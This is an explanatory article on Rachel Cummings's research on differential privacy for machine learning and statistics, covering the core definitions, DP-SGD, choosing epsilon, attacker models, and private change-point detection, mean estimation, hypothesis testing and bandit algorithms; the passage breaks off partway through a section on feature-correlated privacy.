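# Rachel Cummings's research on differential privacy for machine learning

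## Differential privacy and what Cummings studies

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about algorithms that run on personal data. An algorithm satisfies it if changing one person's data changes the probability of any output only slightly. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006, and the US Census Bureau, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Meta and LinkedIn have since deployed it. It addresses the risk that ordinary statistics can reveal information about individuals. If a company publishes its headcount and average salary the day before and the day after someone joins, anyone can work out the newcomer's pay, though neither report contains a name. Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2024) point out in *Advancing Differential Privacy* that many people still believe removing names and other identifiers is enough to protect privacy, and US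 medical privacy law rests on the same belief.

Rachel Cummings works at Columbia University, where she holds an associate professorship in industrial engineering and operations research and a courtesy affiliation in computer science. According to Columbia's page on her research, she designs differentially private algorithms for machine learning, optimization, statistics and economics, and works on the technical, legal and social problems of putting them to use. The randomness that guarantees privacy in these algorithms also makes their results less accurate. Her technical papers, nearly all of them joint work, are mostly about how much accuracy is lost on a given task and how much of that loss a better algorithm can remove.

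### The definition and the basic mechanisms

The formal definition compares two neighboring datasets, D and D′, which differ in a single record (or, in the stricter user-level version, in all the records of one person). Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, a paper that Cummings coauthored, give the standard form. A randomized algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighboring datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

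Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality also holds when D and D′ are swapped. When δ is zero, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely under one dataset as under its neighbor. That factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 22,000 at ε = 10, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

Delta (δ) is a small additive slack that has to stay well below 1/n, where n is the number of records. With δ = 1/n, an algorithm can satisfy the definition at ε = 0 by publishing one randomly chosen record in full, which leaves that person with no privacy protection.

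The amount of noise required depends on the sensitivity Δ, the most that the computed quantity can change between neighboring datasets. The Laplace mechanism computes the true answer and adds a random draw from the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|x|/b), with the scale b set to Δ/ε. Moving from D to D′ shifts the center of the output distribution by at most Δ, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(Δ/b) = e^ε. The mechanism therefore satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0.

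The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, and the usual proof covers values of ε up to about 1. It needs a positive δ because the ratio between the two densities grows without limit in the tails of a bell curve. For a single number, it is worse than the Laplace mechanism. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, its standard deviation is 4.8 times the sensitivity, compared with 1.4 times for Laplace. The Gaussian mechanism is better when the output is a long list of numbers. If one record can change each of 10,000 numbers by 1, the Laplace mechanism has to scale its noise to the total change, which is 10,000, while the Gaussian mechanism scales its noise to the Euclidean length of the change, which is 100. Machine learning produces long lists of numbers, so it mostly uses Gaussian noise.

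### What privacy costs for a simple mean

If 1,000 values all lie between 0 and 1, replacing one person's value changes the sum by at most 1 and the mean by at most 0.001, so the mean has a sensitivity of 0.001. The Laplace scale is then 0.001 at ε = 1 and 0.01 at ε = 0.1. The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times its scale, or about 0.0014 and 0.014 in these two cases.

Whether that noise is large depends on how accurate the mean was without it. If the 1,000 people are a random sample from a larger population, their mean already differs from the population's. Values between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so this sampling error is at most 0.5/√1,000, or 0.0158. The sampling error and the noise are independent, so their squares add. If the sampling error is at its maximum, the noise raises the total error by less than half a percent at ε = 1 and by about a third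 at ε = 0.1.

The outcome changes quickly with dataset size because the noise shrinks as 1/n, while sampling error shrinks only as 1/√n. The table uses the largest possible sampling error and gives every error as a standard deviation.

| Records | Sampling error | Noise at ε = 1 | Noise at ε = 0.1 | Total error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0500 | 0.0141 | 0.1414 | 0.1500 |
| 1,000 | 0.0158 | 0.0014 | 0.0141 | 0.0212 |
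| 100,000 | 0.00158 | 0.000014 | 0.00014 | 0.00159 |

With 100 records and ε = 0.1, privacy triples the error. With 100,000 records at the same ε, it adds well under one percent. The two sources of error are equal at n = 8/ε², which is 8 records at ε = 1 and 800 at ε = 0.1. The same mechanism at the same ε can therefore increase the error far more for a hospital studying a rare disease than for a phone company counting app launches.

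### Repeated use, and one step of DP-SGD

Analysts usually run more than one computation on the same data, and the privacy losses add up under composition. In the simplest rule, two (ε, δ)-private computations are together (2ε, 2δ)-private. This rule is safe but, as Rinberg and colleagues note, it badly overestimates the loss over many computations. For a thousand computations at ε = 0.01 each, simple addition gives a total of ε = 10. The advanced composition theorem of 2010 lowers the bound to about 1.6 if δ is allowed to increase by 0.00001. Privacy accountants, the software that keeps this running total, now use even tighter methods.

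Post-processing a private output, by contrast, cannot weaken its guarantee, provided no one goes back to the data. Any statement about the processed result is also a statement about the original output, and the definition already covers every set of outputs. An analyst can therefore round a noisy count, or reset it to zero if the noise has made it negative, without any further loss of privacy.

DP-SGD, the standard private training method, puts these pieces together. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent trains a model by taking a small batch of examples, computing the gradient (the direction in which each of the model's parameters should move to reduce the error) and taking a small step that way, thousands of times over. Suppose there are 100,000 training examples. One step of DP-SGD then goes like this:

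1. Sample. Each example enters the batch independently with a fixed probability, say 1%, so the batch holds about 1,000 examples.
2. Clip. The algorithm computes a separate gradient for each example and scales down any whose length exceeds a limit C.
3. Add noise. It sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation proportional to C, to every coordinate.
4. Update. It divides by the expected batch size and moves the parameters by that amount times the learning rate.

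Gradients have no natural maximum, so without clipping, one unusual example could pull the model arbitrarily far, and no finite amount of noise would hide it. After clipping, adding or removing an example changes the sum of the gradients by at most C. Random sampling strengthens the guarantee without more noise, because any given person is absent from most batches. A privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss over all the steps. The finished model is post-processing of the noisy gradients, so anyone can query it indefinitely without weakening the guarantee.

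The third operation makes the model less accurate. If C and the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate are both 1, dividing by a batch size of 1,000 reduces the noise per coordinate to 0.001. In a model with a million parameters, the noise vector still has a length of about 1, as long as the longest average gradient that clipping allows. The method can also slow training. Cummings and colleagues explain that a naive implementation loses much of the speed of graphics processors because it has to clip every gradient before averaging, though more careful implementations avoid this.

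### How to read an ε

The definition limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose someone sees the output of a private algorithm and wants to know whether a certain person is in the data. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the output equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times likelier the output is with the person in the data than without. With δ = 0, that multiplier is at most e^ε. An attacker who starts at 50% can therefore end no higher than e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 99.995% at ε = 10. For an attacker who starts at 1%, the limit is 2.7% at ε = 1 and 99.6% at ε = 10.

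The calculation can also be reversed to choose ε. In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) propose that whoever releases the data should decide what limit to accept on an attacker's odds of learning something sensitive, then convert those odds into ε. In the simple case above, if an attacker starts at 50% and may reach at most 60%, ε is ln 1.5, or about 0.4.

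Few people have chosen ε this way. *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon* (2014) found values from 0.01 to 7 in the research literature, often with no explanation. Theorists used to recommend values between 0.01 and 1, according to Cummings and Sarathy (2024), but deployments often go far higher. Cummings and colleagues write that many large deployments ended up with parameters "that provide little if any meaningful privacy". Some experiments with language models use ε = 10 and even 100, where the ceiling is indistinguishable from certainty.

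### Realistic attackers

Real attackers may be unable to reach the 99.995% ceiling. The bound has to hold for an attacker who knows every record except one and has unlimited other information, and hardly anyone is in that position. Damien Desfontaines, in the doctoral thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, calls the assumption unrealistic in many cases and notes that a main reason to study weaker attackers is that protecting against them takes much less noise. If this objection is right, a hospital that sets ε for the worst case gives up accuracy to guard against an attacker it is unlikely to face.

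Cummings takes the objection seriously. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024), which she wrote with Shlomi Hod, Jayshree Sarathy and Marika Swanberg, describes the standard attacker as "far too strong" in many settings and sorts attacks by what a practical attacker might know and want. It divides an attack into three roles: a Crafter who sets up the data, an Attacker who sees the output and makes a guess, and an Evaluator who decides whether the guess succeeded. Different versions of these roles produce different attacks. For example, the Attacker may know all the other records or only the general population, and may want to learn whether a person is in the data or to reconstruct that person's whole record.

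*ATTAXONOMY* uses as its test case a set of birth records that Israel's Ministry of Health released at ε = 9.98. Under a worst-case analysis, an ε that large guarantees almost no privacy. The paper instead examines three realistic attackers. For reconstruction, it gives a more useful bound, which is that the attacker's chance of success is at most e^ε times the baseline chance of guessing the record without seeing the release.

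This is easy to show when records are independent. If the target's record were replaced with a fixed dummy, the output would contain no information about the target, so the attacker could do no better than the baseline. The real dataset is a neighbor of this modified one, so by the definition of differential privacy, the attacker's probability of success on the real dataset is at most e^ε times the baseline.

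At ε = 9.98 and δ = 0, that factor is about 21,600. If a record could take any of a million equally likely values, the attacker's chance rises from one in a million to at most about 2%, which is real protection. If the secret is one of a hundred possibilities, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. So a large ε can be defensible for a detailed record but give no meaningful guarantee for a yes-or-no fact, such as a diagnosis. Swanberg has continued this work in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025).

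Assuming a weaker attacker than the worst case requires guessing what strangers know now and what they will know in ten years, when the data can no longer be recalled. The original definition needs no such guess. Simulated attacks do not settle the matter either because, as Cummings and colleagues stress, a failed attack does not show how the system would fare against a different one. Attacks only establish a minimum for how much the system leaks. The position paper *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) rejects the premise that the difficulty of interpreting ε is a real limitation of differential privacy.

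Some of the pessimism, though, comes from loose bounds on risk and has little to do with who the attacker is. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual conversions from privacy parameters to concrete risks are too pessimistic and inconsistent with one another. Its tighter bounds allow 20% less noise at the same level of risk, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70% in one text classification task. This suggests that calculating risk more precisely can avoid some of the measured accuracy loss from privacy.

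Even with better bounds, somebody must decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Benthall and Cummings (2024) look to social norms for guidance. Contextual integrity is a theory that defines privacy as a flow of information that suits its setting. For example, a patient's diagnosis can properly go to a doctor but not to an employer. Differential privacy describes how much information flows, and contextual integrity provides a standard for judging whether that flow is appropriate, so together they can guide the choice of ε. Their case study is the US Census Bureau. Cummings has since turned to causal games, which are cause-and-effect diagrams in which several players make decisions and receive payoffs. The fairness and accountability conference FAccT accepted her joint paper "Principled Differential Privacy Parameter Tuning with Causal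 Games" in March 2026.

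## Estimating and testing on private data

Many statistics can change a lot when one person's data change, unlike the mean of 1,000 values in the earlier example. A heavy user of an app can supply thousands of records, and one altered event can change a running count at many later moments. In several papers on such problems, Cummings and her coauthors reduce the noise by changing what the algorithm measures or how much it publishes.

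### Finding when a stream changed

A health agency that monitors hospital visits may want to know when an outbreak began without revealing who visited. *Differentially Private Change-Point Detection* (Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues, 2018) gave the first private algorithms designed for this problem. The paper assumes that the records x₁, …, xₙ come from a distribution P₀ until an unknown time k*, and from another distribution P₁ afterward. The analyst specifies both distributions and wants to estimate k*.

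The standard method gives each possible time k a score, the log-likelihood ratio:

ℓ(k) = Σ log [P₁(xᵢ) / P₀(xᵢ)], summed over i = k, …, n.

A record raises the score if it is more likely under P₁ than under P₀, and lowers it if it is less likely. Starting the sum too early includes old records that lower the score, and starting too late leaves out new records that would raise it. The score therefore tends to peak near k*, and the ordinary estimate is the k with the highest score.

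The private version adds independent Laplace noise to all n scores and publishes only the k with the highest noisy score. The noise has scale A/ε, where the sensitivity A is the largest possible value of the log ratio minus the smallest. Under simple composition, publishing all n noisy scores could weaken the guarantee to nε-differential privacy, but publishing only the winning k is ε-differentially private. When one record changes, every score that includes it changes by the same amount, at most A, and the other scores stay the same. A winning k therefore needs at most A more noise to win again, which lowers its probability of winning by a factor of at most e^ε.

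If the probability of yes in a yes/no variable rises from 20% to 80%, each yes adds log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39, to the score, and each no subtracts the same amount. Changing one record from no to yes raises the score by 2 log 4, so A is about 2.77. If the records are no, no, yes, no, no, yes, yes, no, yes, yes, and the change came at the sixth, that position has the highest score, 3 log 4, but four others score 2 log 4. The gap of 1.39 is half the noise scale at ε = 1, so the algorithm would often choose the wrong position.

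With a longer stream, the algorithm can at least rule out distant positions. A candidate position's score is lower than the true change point's by an average of 0.83 for every record between them. The difference between two noise draws has a standard deviation of 5.5 at ε = 1, which equals the average score gap about 7 records from the change. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is 55 and the distance is about 67 records. Collecting more data does not shrink these distances as it would shrink the error in estimating a mean, because records far from the change provide little information about its exact location.

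The paper's accuracy theorem has the same property. With probability at least 1 − β, the ordinary estimate lies within (2A²/C²) log(32/3β) positions of k*. With the same probability, the private estimate lies within the larger of (8A²/C²) log(64/3β) and (4A/Cε) log(16/β) positions. C is the smaller of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between P₀ and P₁, which measure how strongly an average record favors the distribution it came from. In the 20%-to-80% case, C is 0.83, so at β = 0.1 the bound is 104 positions without privacy, 477 at ε = 1 and 677 at ε = 0.1.

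Most of the jump from 104 to 477 comes from the proof technique. The bound stays at 477 however large ε becomes, even though the private algorithm then behaves like the ordinary one. The term containing ε is a better guide to the loss of accuracy from the noise. The paper's introduction wrongly puts this loss at roughly the divergence divided by ε. In the theorem, the divergence is in the denominator, so a larger divergence reduces the loss if A stays the same.

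Simulations are more informative than the bound of 104 positions, which is useless for a stream of 200 records that changes at the 100th. Cummings and colleagues ran 10,000 trials on such streams at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and without privacy. Accuracy was better for a change from 20% to 80% than for one from 20% to 40%, and it fell as ε fell. The algorithm also did well when it looked for a change to 40% and the true change was to 80%. This is useful in practice because looking for the smaller change lowers the sensitivity to 0.98, so the algorithm needs only about a third of the noise it would need to look for a change to 80%.

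For bell curves, the log ratio has no maximum, so the full guarantee is impossible. The paper offers a weaker one that hides the replacement of a record only if the old and new values each come from P₀ or P₁. It does not protect a person whose value fits neither distribution.

In the online version, records keep arriving and the algorithm must also decide when to raise an alarm:

1. It adds Laplace noise of scale 4A/ε to a threshold T, once, at the start.
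2. After each new record, it finds the highest score in a window of the latest n records and adds fresh noise of scale 8A/ε.
3. If the noisy score is below the noisy threshold, it reports no change and waits for the next record.
4. If the score is above the threshold, it runs the offline method on that window at ε/2, publishes the estimated time and stops.

All the comparisons together use ε/2 of the privacy budget, however many records arrive before the alarm, so the total is ε. The error bound grows by a factor of about log n. The threshold has to be high enough to avoid false alarms and low enough to catch a real change, and meeting both conditions requires a longer window. In simulations with a change at record 5,000, a window of 200 was too short, so the researchers used 700. Even that was too short for the bell-curve data, where false alarms were frequent at ε = 0.5 and 1. When the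 algorithm raised an alarm in the right window, it located the change about as accurately as the offline version.

*Privately detecting changes in unknown distributions* (Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues, 2019) covers the case where the analyst knows neither distribution. It replaces the likelihood score with a Mann–Whitney statistic, the fraction of pairs in which the record before k is larger than the record after it. One record can change this fraction only by an amount of order 1/n. The resulting error is of order 1/ε^1.01 offline, regardless of n, and of order log n online. *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* (2025) continues research on known distributions by adding noise to a running version of the likelihood score.

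### Protecting everything one person contributed

These change-point methods hide one record, which is enough if each person supplies only one. A phone keyboard produces a record every time its owner accepts or ignores a suggested word. Hiding one of those records may not hide the owner's general habits, so this setting requires user-level privacy.

Protecting all of a user's records takes much more noise than protecting a single record. If one user supplied 10,000 of 100,000 yes/no records, replacing one record would move the overall mean by at most 0.00001, while replacing all of that user's records could move it by 0.1. Giving every user equal weight would limit this effect, but it would waste the better information that heavy users provide.

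Cummings, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity*, look for a compromise. In their model, each user i has a personal rate pᵢ, such as the share of suggestions that user accepts, and supplies kᵢ yes/no records. The personal rates vary around a population mean p with variance σₚ², and the goal is to estimate p. The average of one user's records has variance

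σᵢ² = p(1 − p)/kᵢ + (1 − 1/kᵢ)σₚ².

More records reduce only the first term. If p is 0.5 and personal rates have a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance is 0.25 with one record from a user, 0.0124 with 100 and 0.0100 with 10,000. The last 9,900 records add little information about the population, even though they reveal a lot about the user.

Without privacy, the best estimate weights each user by 1/σᵢ². The private version limits those weights and each user's possible range:

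1. Split the users. The tenth with the fewest records provide a rough private estimate of p, and a small group with the most records provide one of σₚ². The remaining users go into the final average. Each person is in only one group, so the privacy losses do not add up.
2. Set the weights. Each user's weight is proportional to 1/σᵢ² or T/σᵢ, whichever is smaller. The algorithm chooses the limit T to minimize the sum of the sampling variance and the variance of the privacy noise.
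3. Truncate. The algorithm moves any user's average that falls outside an interval around the rough estimate of p to the nearest end of it. The interval is narrower for users with more records, whose averages should lie closer to p.
4. Add Laplace noise, scaled to the largest product of a user's weight and interval width, divided by ε.

Heavy users get large weights but narrow intervals, so the product of weight and interval width stays small. In the paper's example, the most active of n users has n records, the next has n/2, the next n/3 and so on, and personal rates differ very little. With 10,000 users, and ignoring constant factors, the sampling error is about 0.003. Adding noise directly to the ordinary estimate would contribute an error of about 0.11/ε, compared with 0.003/ε after truncation.

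Earlier methods discarded users with fewer records than the median and used only the median number of records from everyone else. If 100 of 10,000 users have 10,000 records each and the others have one, the median is one and nearly all the data go unused. If all users in this example also have the same underlying rate, the new weights reduce the sampling error by a factor of about ten.

Under the paper's conditions, the private estimator's variance is within a constant factor of that of an idealized private estimator that already knows p and the variances. The idealized estimator's variance is within logarithmic factors of the lowest that any unbiased private estimator can achieve. For a fixed ε and enough users, privacy therefore increases the variance by at most logarithmic factors. The theorem does not give the size of the constant, so a company cannot use it to calculate how many users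 it needs.

The conditions also exclude some realistic data, because no user may have more than roughly nε/log n times as many records as the median user. The n/i example exceeds this limit, so its figures hold only for the idealized estimator. The model also assumes that how much data people have is unrelated to their personal rates. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false, for example if people who write more also write differently. If the number of records each user has is also secret, another algorithm protects it under stricter conditions.

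### Controlling false discoveries

Noise affects hypothesis tests differently, because a small error can reverse a yes-or-no decision. An analyst who runs 250 tests at the 5% significance level should expect 12.5 false positives if no effect is real. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Online methods control this rate as tests arrive one by one. They start with an allowance for error, use part of it on each test and regain some with each discovery. The remaining allowance determines how small the next p-value must be.

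With a target rate of 20% spread evenly over 800 tests, that threshold starts below 0.00025. Laplace noise of scale 0.01 would push a p-value of 0.005 below it nearly a third of the time. If there is no real effect, this produces a false discovery that was not accounted for in the budget.

In *PAPRIKA*, Zhang, Kamath and Cummings (2020) tried this naive approach as a baseline at ε = 5. They added Laplace noise to each p-value and passed the result to SAFFRON, a standard non-private method. Between 94% and 99% of the baseline's discoveries were false, and it found about half of the real effects, which is about as well as tossing a coin for each hypothesis would do.

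Their own algorithm, PAPRIKA, adds noise to the logarithm of the p-value instead. For the tests they study, changing one person's data can change a p-value a lot in absolute terms but only by a small factor e^η, unless the p-value is already tiny. The logarithm therefore has a sensitivity of only about η. The algorithm handles each test as follows:

1. It sets the threshold using only the decisions it has already published, so the threshold reveals nothing new.
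2. It screens out p-values above a loose limit. This screen uses no noise, and the δ in the guarantee covers the small chance that it affects the result.
3. It adds noise to the log p-value and to the log threshold, in proportion to ηc/ε, where c is the maximum number of discoveries. As in online change detection, results below the bar for discovery do not use up further privacy budget.
4. It lowers the log threshold by a safety margin, so that noise alone rarely produces a discovery.

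The false discovery rate after t tests is at most α + δt if the budget rule targets a rate of α and the p-values of the false hypotheses are independent of one another and of the other p-values. No comparable theorem exists for power, the share of real effects found, even for SAFFRON without privacy. The researchers measured power in simulations with 1,000 people, 800 hypotheses, a limit of 40 discoveries and a target false discovery rate of 20%. The table gives the power of the better of two PAPRIKA variants on yes/no data, where a real effect raises the probability of yes from 50% to 75%.

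| Share of hypotheses with a real effect | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | Matching SAFFRON variant, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 2% | 84.4% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 93.8% |
| 3% | 45.7% | 69.4% | 84.9% | 92.3% |
| 4% | 60.4% | 75.6% | 86.0% | 97.0% |
| 5% | 56.0% | 81.5% | 93.8% | 97.1% |

This variant's false discovery rate never exceeded 6%, so the harm from adding privacy was missed discoveries. The other variant usually found fewer real effects, and its false discovery rate reached 16.8% at ε = 3. On a second kind of data, the better variant's power at ε = 3 fell from 99.5% when 1% of the effects were real to 39.4% when 5% were. SAFFRON found all the real effects.

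These results come with weak privacy. At ε = 3, an attacker's confidence that a person is in the dataset can rise from 50% to 95%, and the setup allowed δ to be as large as 0.00025, a quarter of 1/n. The safety margin was only about a quarter of what the privacy proof requires. Differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset and simulations cover only a few, so Zhang and colleagues are not convincing when they argue that the guarantee still holds as long as the measured false discovery rate stays below the target. A larger margin would fix the problem but lower the statistical power.

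### Counting distinct items as they come and go

A company may want to publish, at every moment, how many different activities its users have open. If activities can only start, one event has a limited effect on the count, and private algorithms have error that grows only as a power of log T over T events. The problem is much harder with deletions, when activities can also close. If someone opens and closes the same activity repeatedly, removing the first opening from the data means that openings never again outnumber closings, so every later rise and fall the activity caused in the count disappears too.

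Cummings, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Space-Efficient Algorithms for Counting Distinct Elements in the Turnstile Model*, reduce this effect by limiting how often an item may appear. If no item appears more than W times, both the additive error and the memory are about √W, up to logarithmic factors. If no limit is known in advance, the algorithm puts frequent items on a blocklist and ignores them afterwards. The blocklist takes about T/W memory. Setting W to T^(2/3) makes T/W equal to √W, so both the error and the memory are about T^(1/3).

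For a million events, that is about 100 before constants and logarithms. An earlier algorithm already achieved this error but needed memory proportional to T. No private algorithm can reduce the error below about T^(1/4), which is 32 for a million events, and it is not known whether any can reach that figure. In exchange for using less memory, the count may also be off by a chosen percentage. If the true count is 100,000 and the percentage is 1%, this adds an error of up to 1,000, ten times the additive error. The guarantee covers only one event at a time, so it protects someone who opens hundreds of activities much less than the user-level method for means would.

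### Using the published numbers

People who use noisy statistics need to know how far to trust them. In the earlier example of a mean of 1,000 values at ε = 0.1, an analyst who ignores the privacy noise might calculate a 95% confidence interval of ±0.031. When the sampling error is at its maximum, that interval contains the true mean only about 86% of the time. The analyst can widen the interval to correct for this if the publisher discloses how much noise it added. *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025), a study for CHI 2026, a human–computer interaction conference, examines how data users work with privacy-protected Wikipedia data.

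On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) barred added noise from all Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis statistics, citing only the general aim of "accurate and objective information". According to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026), Census officials have said that noise erodes trust because the techniques are hard to explain. Dwork and other privacy researchers, in *An American privacy emergency* (2026), and Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, object that the ban will make published statistics less useful, less private or both.

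## Private learning algorithms and their accuracy costs

The methods described so far add noise to a calculation that would otherwise give a fixed answer. Some learning algorithms already make random choices, and that randomness can protect the privacy of the people in the data without extra noise.

### An algorithm that is already random

Suppose a clinic has five treatments and wants to find the best one while giving as few patients as possible a worse one. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, and each treatment is an arm. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, is one of the oldest methods for it. Ou, Avella Medina and Cummings (2024), in *Thompson Sampling Itself is Differentially Private*, studied a standard version in which every reward lies between 0 and 1. Each round goes like this:

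1. For each arm, draw a random number from a bell curve. The curve's center is the arm's total reward so far divided by n + 1, and its variance is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of times the algorithm has played that arm.
2. Play the arm with the highest draw.
3. Observe the reward and update that arm's center and count.

An outsider sees which arms the algorithm played but not the rewards, which in the clinic are patients' outcomes. Neighboring datasets differ in one reward. If an arm has n observed rewards, changing one moves the mean of the arm's distribution by at most 1/(n + 1), while a draw from that distribution has a standard deviation of 1/√(n + 1). The draw is therefore an instance of the Gaussian mechanism, with noise √(n + 1) times the sensitivity. An arm without rewards has no data to protect, so the worst case is n = 1. Picking the arm with the highest draw is post-processing,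 which causes no further privacy loss.

Ou and her coauthors state the guarantee in Gaussian differential privacy (GDP), a version of differential privacy that handles repeated Gaussian noise well. An algorithm satisfies η-GDP if distinguishing neighboring datasets from its output is at least as hard as determining whether a single draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or mean η, both with standard deviation 1. One round of Thompson sampling satisfies GDP with η = √(1/2), or about 0.71. An attacker who initially considers two neighboring datasets equally likely can then identify the right one at most 64% of the time. In the usual (ε, δ) terms, ε is about 2.9 at δ = 0.00001.

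The squares of η add up over T rounds, which gives √(T/2)-GDP. The limit on how often an attacker can guess correctly rises to 87% after 10 rounds and 99.98% after 100. After 1,000 rounds, ε is about 340 at the same δ, so the proven guarantee gives almost no protection in a long run. The algorithm is unmodified, so it loses no accuracy. Its regret, the expected reward it loses compared with always playing the best arm, is still at most of order √(NT log N) for N arms.

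The actual privacy loss may be smaller than the proof's bound. The proof assumes that the algorithm publishes its draws, but the algorithm publishes only the winning arm. The proof also assumes that the algorithm has played the affected arm only once. If the algorithm played one arm in all 100,000 rounds, each reward's influence would keep shrinking, and the same sum would give an η of about 3.3 instead of 224. The patient most at risk is the one whose treatment the algorithm tried once and dropped, because that single outcome keeps its full weight in every later round.

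The algorithm can strengthen its privacy guarantee by playing every arm b times before it starts choosing and by multiplying the variance of its draws by c. With both changes, it satisfies √(T/(c(b + 1)))-GDP. The initial plays ignore what the algorithm has learned and add bN to the regret bound. The extra variance makes later choices more random and multiplies the rest of the bound by c.

Ou and colleagues simulated 100,000 rounds with five yes/no arms, whose success rates ran from 75% down to 25%. Their strictest setting was η = 1, or ε of about 4.4 at δ = 0.00001, which requires c(b + 1) to be 100,000. Neither change can achieve this alone:

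- With no opening plays, c has to be 100,000. Even after 20,000 plays of each arm, the draws have a standard deviation of 2.2, which swamps the differences between success rates.
- With no extra variance, the algorithm would have to play each of the five arms almost 100,000 times before starting, five times the length of the whole experiment.

A mixture works much better. With b = 999 and c = 100, for example, the opening plays lose about 1,250 expected successes, compared with 25,000 for choosing at random throughout. In the simulations, regret was lowest at intermediate values of both b and c, and the best pair depended on η. A second set with rewards from truncated exponential distributions showed the same pattern. Thompson sampling therefore provides privacy without adding regret only while the guarantee is weak or the run is short.

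### The shape of the noise

Most private training needs added noise, usually Laplace or Gaussian. Both belong to the generalized Gaussian family, which has density proportional to exp(−|x|^β/σ). Laplace noise has β = 1 and Gaussian noise has β = 2. A larger β makes extreme draws rarer, but σ must increase to keep the same privacy. Rinberg and colleagues tested whether some other β would produce more accurate models at the same ε and δ.

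They first changed the noise in DP-SGD, trying values of β from 1 to 2 on four tasks: recognizing objects in photographs (CIFAR-10), reading house numbers, predicting income from census records, and sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Gaussian noise (β = 2) did at least as well as noise with the other values. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Privacy accountant | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
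|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, Gaussian noise | Rényi (older) | 60.3% | 67.2% | 69.3% |
| DP-SGD, Gaussian noise | PRV (tighter) | 63.5% | 67.6% | 69.2% |
| DP-SGD, best β from 1 to 2 | PRV (tighter) | 63.7% | 67.7% | 69.4% |

The best β was 2 at every ε, so the last row is Gaussian noise again. Its accuracy is 0.1 or 0.2 points higher than in the row above, which is about the size of the variation between runs. The choice of accountant mattered more. The tighter one raised accuracy by 3.2 points at ε = 1, because it allowed less noise for the same guarantee, but made no real difference at ε = 3. Even with the tighter accountant, lowering ε from 3 to 1 reduced accuracy by nearly six points. These are the best results over many training settings, so someone who trains a model once should expect slightly lower accuracy.

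β has little effect, probably because training adds up noise from many steps, and such sums come to resemble a bell curve whatever distribution the individual draws come from.

The second test used PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which adds noise to votes instead of gradients. PATE splits the private data into separate parts and trains one "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on the label of a public, unlabeled example. The algorithm then adds noise to the vote counts and publishes only the winning label. A "student" model learns from the public examples and these labels. Each person's data is used to train only one teacher, so it can change only one vote.

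Rinberg and colleagues tried 20 values of β from 1 to 4 on 10,000 sets of votes by 250 teachers on handwritten digits and another 10,000 on house numbers. The share of correct labels was roughly the same for β between 1 and 2.5 and slightly lower above that. In simulated votes where the correct label had the most support, values near 2 were close to optimal.

The DP-SGD test stopped at β = 2 for computational reasons. The accountant estimates the privacy loss from millions of random noise draws. One-dimensional draws are enough for β up to 2, however many parameters the model has, but above 2 each draw needs as many dimensions as the model has parameters, often more than a million. An earlier version of the paper said one-dimensional draws were enough for every β, an error that Matthew Joseph pointed out. Because the test did not cover values above 2, one of them could still beat Gaussian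 noise in DP-SGD, although the PATE results give little reason to expect a large gain.

### Protecting some features less

If the shape of the noise hardly matters, a large improvement in accuracy must come from adding less noise. One way to do this is to weaken the privacy guarantee for data that people consider less sensitive. Standard differential privacy protects a patient's age group as strictly as their blood pressure. Some researchers have proposed treating features like age as public, but blood pressure depends on age, so publishing one reveals something about the other.

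In *Integrating Feature Correlation in Differential Privacy with Applications in DP-ERM* (2026), Cummings and two coauthors propose a compromise called CorrDP. It starts from a division of the features into sensitive and insensitive ones. Neighboring datasets differ in either the sensitive or the insensitive features of one person's record. CorrDP replaces the factor e^ε in the definition of differential privacy with e^(ε/d), where d lies between 0 and 1. When the sensitive features change, d is 1, which gives the standard guarantee. When the insensitive features change, d measures how much the change reveals about the sensitive ones. In that case, d is the total variation distance between the distributions of the sensitive features given the old and new insensitive values, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event.

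In the paper's example, the sensitive feature is a yes/no variable and the insensitive one is either 1 or 2. The probability of yes is 1/3 when the insensitive feature is 1 and 2/3 when it is 2. The difference between these probabilities gives d = 1/3, so the factor is e^(3ε). At ε = 1 that is about 20, compared with 2.7 for the sensitive feature.

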